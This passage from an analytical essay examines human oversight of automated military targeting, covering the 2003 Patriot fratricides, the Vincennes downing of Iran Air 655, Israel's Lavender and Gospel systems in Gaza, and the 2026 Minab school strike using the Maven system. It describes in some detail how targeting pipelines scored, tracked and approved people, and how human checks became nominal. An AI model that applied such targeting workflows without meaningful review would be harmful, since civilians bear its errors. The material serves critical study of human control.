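US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). But the British inquiry found those rules too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled. It also criticised the training. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had done little to teach them to identify false alarms. The crew could have refused to fire, but neither their training nor their screen gave them a reason to do so.

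### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 fighter received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, according to the AI Incident Database, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had been tracking the fighter by mistake. This time it was the pilot who trusted a warning and mistook its source. The soldiers on the ground thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

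Patriot commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby while keeping the software in automatic mode, so that no missile could be fired until somebody had checked again and returned a launcher to ready.

Crews already had reasons to doubt their screens. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw friendly aircraft appear as incoming missiles, and more often saw missiles on the screens where there was nothing. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, threw open the door of the battalion's operations centre and yelled "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could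 not practise recognising them.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which agreed. Seconds later a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's inquiry found that these reports made everyone increasingly confident. The command centre ordered a launch, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

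Hawley, by contrast, attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and believes that it never represented White's aircraft. In his account, the Patriot's missile flew towards a target that did not exist, searched for it with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. The tactical director at the command centre had given the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush. Commanders had introduced the standby procedure to add a human decision, but an order that sounded like preparation ended up serving as the decision to fire.

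On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. A second radar helps confirm a track only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Shared interference, or identical software misreading the same aircraft, could cause the same error in both.

Riggs's sources said that the symbol did not resemble any earlier false track. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at missile or aircraft speed, but the battery fired its Patriots before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, a battery's screen also began to show the other F/A-18 as a missile. The officers there had more time and, despite orders to launch, held their fire to examine the flight data. This comparison suggests that a little more time could have saved White, but it rests on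 unnamed sources, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

Investigators did not settle how much individuals were to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, but Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight.

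### Training crews to trust the system

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and none caused damage. It attributed the accidents partly to Mode 4 IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and partly to weak links between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also found that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Like the British inquiry, it noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

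Hawley doubts that this is easy to do. American policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Before the war, the Army had judged crews largely on rote drills, which did not prepare them for ambiguous cases. Hawley has an interest in this explanation because his own warnings had gone unheeded, but the two official inquiries support him on the training.

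The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it continued to move soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile may arrive before a crew can get permission.

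### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many objects at once but cannot identify types of aircraft. The crew had to do that themselves, working at consoles and talking over headsets in the combat information centre. Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and the Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

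The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American commanders had received warnings of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's tapes contain only the airliner's civilian code. The operator's equipment may have picked up a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the area it queried did not follow the airliner unless the operator adjusted it by hand. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement.

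Rogers had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Then a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free and was shouting by the end. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily throughout and was at about 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. Several crew members remembered it at around 7,800 feet. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed on the report of a descent without checking the read-out in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

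The displays made this mistake easier to make. The four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show live altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a console. Rogers's own screen was set to the gunboats. Too many operators had joined the voice circuit reserved for senior staff, which made it hard to pass information. One of the ship's two guns had also jammed, and the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and equipment to the floor.

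The airliner's track number may have added to the confusion. Bode and Watts (2021) explain in *Meaning-less Human Control* that Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131, the number another American ship, the USS Sides, was using for it. Rogers did not know about the change. The number 4474 was reassigned to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have seen data for a descending aircraft.

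The Pentagon's timeline shows that one operator did call up track number 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was about 380. The similar speeds suggest that the crew may have read the wrong aircraft's data, but the timeline doesn't show that the petty officer who reported the descent had looked up 4474.

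Investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, found their explanation the most reasonable, including "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of what is happening reject or misread evidence that does not fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

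Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from its true height. He still recommended finding a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

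### Opposite mistakes about the machine

The Patriot crews showed automation bias when they acted on a wrong classification. The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake when they believed a colleague's report over correct data. Bode and Watts note that some analysts call this "under-trust", although they put more weight on how complex it is for people and machines to work together. The term fits only loosely, because nobody on the Vincennes had decided that Aegis was unreliable. The adviser did not look at the read-out, and the crew had readily believed another electronic signal, the supposed F-14 code. The crew's mistake is also not a clear case of algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice that researchers have measured in experiments.

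An instruction to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado, though the British inquiry's evidence suggests that waiting offered the best chance. On the Vincennes, the same instruction could have done harm by giving the crew another reason to trust a shouted report over the number on the console. A rule requiring the crew to check one particular fact before firing would have been more useful there, and perhaps also in White's case if the track was his aircraft.

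### How much strain explains

The investigators' findings point to several kinds of cause.

| Incident | Workload or interface | Equipment, software or rules | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | One minute to decide | Broad missile criteria, weak rules of engagement, missing communications and codes, faulty IFF | No published finding |
| F/A-18 | Seconds to decide, speed shown only on a separate tab | False classification or false track, automatic mode | No published finding |
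| Iran Air 655 | Gun battle, crowded voice circuits, no live altitude on large screens | Misleading IFF reading, reused track number | Named as one possible influence |

Strain on the crew explains little about the Tornado shootdown, because a calm, rested crew with the same screen, training and rules could easily have fired. Time pressure mattered more in the F/A-18 shootdown, but so did the system's automatic mode, in which an order to prepare resulted in a launch.

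The evidence that strain contributed to the error is strongest for the Vincennes, where correct altitude data were available but crew members under pressure reported that the climbing airliner was descending. The closest comparison is the Sides, which was about 18 miles away and not fighting gunboats. Its crew had much the same radar information, some of them identified the aircraft as a civilian flight, and their captain judged it harmless. But the airliner was not heading for the Sides, so the ship's captain also had less to fear and less need to decide quickly.

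There is much less evidence of fatigue. Crist listed "physiological fatigue" among the influences on the petty officer, along with combat, stress and tension, but the published findings of fact do not record how long anyone on the Vincennes had slept. The crew had been at battle stations for about 40 minutes. Both Patriot shootdowns happened at night, the first shortly before three in the morning and the second just after midnight. Night work impairs attention, but without information about the crews' sleep or shifts, the timing is only a reason to suspect fatigue.

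After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley blames the difficulty of staying vigilant for so long. But the vigilance decrement is a failure to notice rare signals, and the Patriot crews noticed theirs promptly. A long, uneventful watch more likely hurt them by leaving them with a poor grasp of what else was in the sky when the alarm came.

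Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. Despite the risk of alert fatigue, the battery that fired at White did not dismiss the track it saw, probably because the symbol looked unusually convincing and the crew believed that the missile was about to hit them. The next day, according to Riggs's sources, the same battery saw 15 missile tracks at once, lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire, which probably spared friendly aircraft.

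After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years researching decisions under stress and redesigned parts of the Aegis display. Even so, in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the inquiry found a series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes had judged that its captain, Rogers, acted prudently on the information he had. The Gettysburg investigators called its captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it.

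### A diminished role for the operator

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several accidents in detail. They conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who have little to do most of the time but face an impossibly complex task when something goes wrong. In automatic mode, some of the short-range systems in the catalogue reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. Bode and Watts doubt anyone can deliberate in that time. They also fear that governments have quietly come to accept this reduced role as normal, even as diplomats negotiate over meaningful human control.

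Like Sharkey, they want operators to know the situation and be able to abort an attack. They add that operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, and be able to question its choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado met few of these conditions. It had no wider view of the airspace, and its training had not covered how the software could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile.

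The accidents support the conclusion only in part. The Vincennes crew identified the aircraft, interpreted its movements and decided to fire, so their role was not diminished. In several cases, isolation also explains as much as automation does. When a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, its operators were probably working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support a launcher. The Iranian operator who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts also chose cases in which something had gone wrong, and such cases can show how control fails but not how often.

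Hawley, whose work they draw on, shares much of their pessimism about supervision but makes the strongest case for keeping a high degree of automation. In a mass missile attack, nobody could approve each interception in time, and operators who trusted the system too little would interfere with it and let missiles through. He therefore wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. That requires long practice with difficult cases, and Hawley admits that he no longer knows what training would be adequate for the job.

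## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems: how long approval took

An Israeli intelligence officer who approved targets in Gaza told a journalist that he had spent about 20 seconds on each approval. The Israeli military rejects the journalist's account, and three American researchers think such reports were probably wrong. A Patriot crew may have a minute to decide because a missile could be about to hit it, but the Israeli officers seldom faced that kind of deadline, since many of the people they marked were at home with their families. If he was right, it matters a great deal whether officers were too tired or busy to judge, or whether their superiors had told them not to.

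### What the two systems did

Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems that Israel used in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender rated people as suspected militants. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures as targets.

Much of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war spoke to him anonymously. They said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones or addresses.

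The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender with the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, explains how the software scores people in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). It starts with a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unknown, then measures how closely each person's data resemble those of the confirmed militants. The scores therefore depend on whom the army counts as a confirmed militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included civil defence workers. Software trained on their data would tend to give high scores to people with similar civilian habits.

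The scores become a list of targets only when somebody sets a threshold. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 people, but that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list filled up with police officers and civil defence staff.

Less is known about Gospel. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation of both systems, also published in the NZ Herald, describes Gospel as an umbrella system built on hundreds of algorithms, which gave soldiers the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. Some algorithms compared years of satellite pictures to find signs of digging. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the system produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets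 in 35 days, more than 400 a day (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*).

### From score to strike

In earlier wars, according to +972's sources, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence of the person's rank, find the house and establish that the person was inside. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. The sources described these steps for a junior suspect:

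1. **Threshold.** Staff chose the score above which Lavender marked people as targets. One such choice covered thousands of people.
2. **Sex check.** An officer confirmed that the marked person was a man, for example by listening to his voice.
3. **Tracking.** Officers entered the name into programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted a targeting officer when the person came home. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.
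4. **Civilian harm.** Staff compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit, which the sources put at up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks. Software estimated how many people were in the house.
5. **Strike.** Aircraft bombed the house. Sometimes the target was no longer there, because nobody had checked again.

Only the sex check required anyone to consider whether Lavender had marked the right person. The army assumed that a marked woman was an error, because Hamas's military wing has no women. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could not catch these mistakes, so an officer would approve a wrongly marked man as readily as a militant.

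The estimate of civilian harm also relied on software. A soldier told the Post that his unit used a program to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided that number by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building got a green light and a commander decided whether to bomb it. The program missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

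The Post describes a shorter route for Gospel, in which an analyst vetted a recommendation and a senior officer then added it to the target bank, the army's store of approved targets. Before the war, analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a military lawyer had to validate it. Senior commanders were unlikely to catch an algorithm's mistakes because the intelligence reports they received did not show whether a finding came from software or a person.

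### The 20-second claim and the denial

B. told +972 that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and that he did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He and his colleagues had checked more carefully at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found it was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists wholesale. From then on, the sources said, they were expected to treat Lavender's output as an order, without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone.

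The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called some of the claims "baseless in fact" in a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). According to the IDF, Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and no AI system predicts whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

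The denial that software predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, using a threshold the unit set. He insisted that people made the final decisions. The claim about directives is easier to accept, but staff may not carry out a check that the army requires.

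In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He suggests that the military was describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing how they had used it. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan maintain that the software is only a preliminary stage, and that lawyers and more senior officers then examine its recommendations. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject the recommendations.

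Elliott doubts that these later checks could keep up. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target and 43 targets in a 12-hour shift. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that legal review of every target is the best practice when feasible but is not always possible, and that its absence does not show a permissive attitude to targeting. Cox also objected to relying on anonymous sources. Elliott's figures are not direct evidence about the 20-second claim, because they cover the first four days, when the army could still draw on targets it had stored before the war and, by +972's account, had not yet adopted Lavender's lists wholesale.

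### Minutes, hours or seconds

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's "target factory" around the clock early in the war. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender, and vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. This person accepted that the army had to cut the work in half in wartime, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

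In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of American cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They cite only the Post's article for this conclusion.

The Post's range of three minutes to five hours contradicts any claim that all reviews took seconds. But its account of checks only for whether the target was male supports B.'s account, because hearing whether a voice is male takes little time. Practice may have differed between units, from week to week, and between junior and senior targets. The same anonymous sources may have spoken to both publications, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker support than it seems.

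Kahn and colleagues make a stronger argument about commanders' confidence levels, and +972's own witnesses support it. The decision to accept a 10 percent error rate came before the 20-second reviews and was the reason for them. Commanders who consider a list good enough have little reason to require a long check of each name.

Later evidence adds more about the scale of AI use than about the length of reviews. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week of the attack. In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's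 Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film has four times as many witnesses as the 2024 article, but the same journalist worked on both, so it does not independently confirm the article.

### What the times imply

Nobody has shown that officers reviewed all 37,000 people, or that they spent the same time on each. Witnesses disagree about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after the first week or two, while another said the whole Lavender list went into the tracking programs a few weeks into the war. The figures below are therefore hypothetical and based on the assumption that staff reviewed the full list at a given speed.

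These figures are based on the assumptions that the Post's 300 soldiers worked in two 12-hour shifts, with 150 on duty at a time, and that 30 of those 150 did nothing but review Lavender's list. In the last column, B.'s "dozens" a day is taken to mean 60.

| Time per person | Total for 37,000 | With 30 reviewers always on duty | One officer's 60 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 7 hours | 20 minutes |
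| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 2.6 days | 3 hours |
| 20 minutes | About 12,300 hours | 17 days | 20 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 257 days | 300 hours |

On these assumptions, the army had enough staff to give every person on the list a 20-minute review in less than three weeks, though that would have been slow for commanders who wanted thousands of targets at once. B.'s own approvals would have taken only about 20 minutes of his day. Unless his other duties were very heavy, he could have spent three minutes on each approval, but not 20 minutes.

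If 10 percent of the list was wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer who approved everything would be right nine times in ten but would catch none of these errors. If a 20-minute review caught 80 percent of them (an invented figure), it would remove 2,960 people from the list and take about 12,100 extra hours. That is roughly four hours for each person removed, which is very little compared with the lives of that person and everyone else in the house.

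One of +972's sources said that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error. His reasoning resembles that of doctors who dismiss drug alerts because most are false, but a mistake in targeting does far more harm, and the people harmed are outside the army.

The 10 percent figure is uncertain. With a sample of 300, chance alone would put the number of wrong entries anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The score threshold matters more. When staff lowered it to find more targets, they included people who resembled known militants less closely, so the error rate probably rose above what the sample had shown. The sample was also used to check whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and an affiliated person may not be a fighter.

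### Strain or instruction

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews came from automation bias, pressure to approve targets in quantity and "old-fashioned analyst fatigue". Fatigue is plausible because the targeting operation ran day and night, but by the standard applied to the Patriot crews it is only a suspicion. RUSI offers it as a likely cause without evidence of how long analysts worked or slept, and none of the officers quoted by +972 or the Post blamed tiredness for a wrong approval.

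There is much more evidence that instructions kept the checks short than that fatigue did. By the officers' account, the short check became the protocol after the sample, and it applied however rested an officer was. The army also relaxed its rule on confirming Lavender's predictions. B. said that on days without enough targets, staff lowered the threshold while superiors shouted at them to bring more. In 2023 a source on Gospel, quoted by Common Dreams, similarly described a unit that had no time to examine targets in depth and believed "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

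Some of the pressure came from the top of government. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the army had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings.

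More sleep would not have changed B.'s approvals, because the protocol required him only to hear a man's voice before approving the target. To reject a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, he would have needed the raw intelligence, time to read it and permission to act on what he found. Sleep could help an exhausted analyst who must find two sources for each target, since fatigue may lead that analyst to misread the sources or give up too early.

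Automation bias is also an incomplete explanation. Keating suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that overreliance on AI may already have led to civilian deaths in Gaza. But automation bias usually describes people who could check a recommendation and trust it too readily. An officer who approves a recommendation under orders may not trust the software at all. The bias may have affected the commanders higher up who took one sample as enough reason to stop checking.

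Quotas act as instructions, but they can also strain the officers who have to meet them. An officer who has to approve 60 people a day cannot spend 20 minutes on each, and trying to review them properly leads to overload. More staff would relieve that overload, but would not restore judgement if the protocol still required officers to check only whether the target was a man. Time-stamped approvals and duty rosters could help distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of instruction. Reviews that grew shorter or less accurate towards the end of each shift would point to fatigue, while a sudden drop in length or accuracy across all shifts when the rule changed would point to instruction.

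Grief and anger also strained the officers. B. said everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The software may have kept some of that anger out of individual reviews. But other officers described a vengeful atmosphere and "hysteria in the professional ranks", and all six said the attack had greatly influenced the rules on whom the army could bomb and how many civilians it could kill. If so, anger affected each targeting decision through the rules, even when the officer who approved it was calm.

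## The Maven targeting system and the 2026 Minab school strike

Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets said that orders from above had kept their checks short. American commanders reportedly skipped a different check when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. Their databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence on targets was years out of date, but according to CNN's sources, the commanders approved strikes without having it verified again. On 28 February, the first morning of the war, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

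American forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform for intelligence and command. Many people at first blamed the AI, but later evidence points mainly to an old database entry and to people who had chances to correct it.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven to speed up targeting with software that could recognise people and vehicles in drone video and other imagery. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Google was the project's first technology partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests about its role, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

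In Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a single on-screen view of the battlefield, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained in a talk reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The software also identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target, and proposed a direction of attack and a munition. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

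Maven saves time because staff no longer have to search each source separately, compare what they find and pass the result to planners, who then look for an available ship or aircraft. None of those steps establishes a building's current use. Somebody still has to look at recent evidence, and Maven can display only the evidence it receives.

Maven's advocates claim that about 20 people using it can do targeting work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Even if that is right, the comparison measures how many targets each person can produce. A staff of 20 also has far fewer people who might know or notice that a building has changed hands.

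Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures describe an earlier version of the software and have little bearing on Minab, where the mistake was about who used the building.

### A thousand targets in a day

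*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. The Decoder instead reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Some suggested targets may not have been attacked, and neither figure shows how many of the targets struck were suggested by the software.

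A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. That interval would equal the review time per target, and be comparable with the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets, only if staff had found and approved every target that day, one after another. If 50 reviewers (an invented figure) had been on duty throughout the day, they could have spent 72 minutes on each target. If staff had also prepared 900 of the targets before the war, the reviewers could have spent 12 hours on each of the remaining 100.

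The calculation therefore depends on how many targets were ready beforehand, and the evidence for that number is only indirect. The Decoder reports that Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, reviewed targets before the operation. The entry for the school was years old. The pace also dropped after the first day, to an average of about 400 targets a day for the rest of the month. A stock of prepared targets could explain that drop, but so could launching everything available on the first morning.

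The number of targets struck per hour therefore can't be used to measure review time. For a target prepared in advance, the time since somebody last confirmed what was there matters more. An analyst might have spent a whole day on a building, but that work would be worthless if a school had since moved in.

### How the school stayed on the target list

American intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's ruling system. According to The New York Times (2026), the school building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures the newspaper examined showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that it had three public entrances. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. An analyst with a recent picture and a few minutes to study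 it would have had good reason to doubt that the building was still military.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated its entry.

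That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out deficiencies in the system in 2020.

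The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both databases, supplied the "target coding" that labelled the school a military target when the file went to Central Command. Investigators did not at first understand how such old data had got through. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* likewise reports that Central Command took its coordinates from outdated data. The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, also identified an intelligence error on the target list as the probable cause.

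The age of the imagery only partly explains why the label survived. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it was taken at least three years after the fence went up and in the same year that the analyst noticed the changes, so even these old pictures may have shown enough to raise a doubt. The label also survived because the person who doubted it recorded the doubt in a different system from the one used by the people who chose the targets.

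### The warnings and the approval

Reviewers who could not see the 2019 note still had another reason to check. The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. CNN's sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

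These sources are anonymous, and at least some of them are critical of how Central Command has handled the case. But their account of the warnings is specific enough that, if it is wrong, the Pentagon could refute it by publishing the file.

The analyst's note would have been much more informative than a warning that data is old, because it described a change at this particular site. The warning could have applied to any file that nobody had touched for years, and most such files may still have been accurate. Staff who prepared targets may have developed alert fatigue, as hospital doctors do, but CNN's sources describe a decision by senior commanders who wanted targets quickly, and even a rested analyst could not have overruled that decision.

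Commanders also had a more thorough check available, an optional process called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. American doctrine makes commanders responsible for distinguishing military objects from civilian ones. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone started the process for the targets in Iran.

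There was more time to check targets than the Patriot crews had in 2003. The United States and Israel chose when to attack Iran, and a school or a naval base would have been in the same place a week later. If 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried warnings and each new check took half an hour, twenty analysts could have checked all 400 in ten hours. The work would still have been possible if the real figures were several times larger.

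The strike therefore formally had a human in the loop, since commanders approved it and could have refused. However, if they approved every target whose data was old, their approval could not catch this kind of error, because they were as likely to approve a former base that had become a school as one that was still a base. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition was also not met, because the children's presence had no effect on the decision.

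### How many people died

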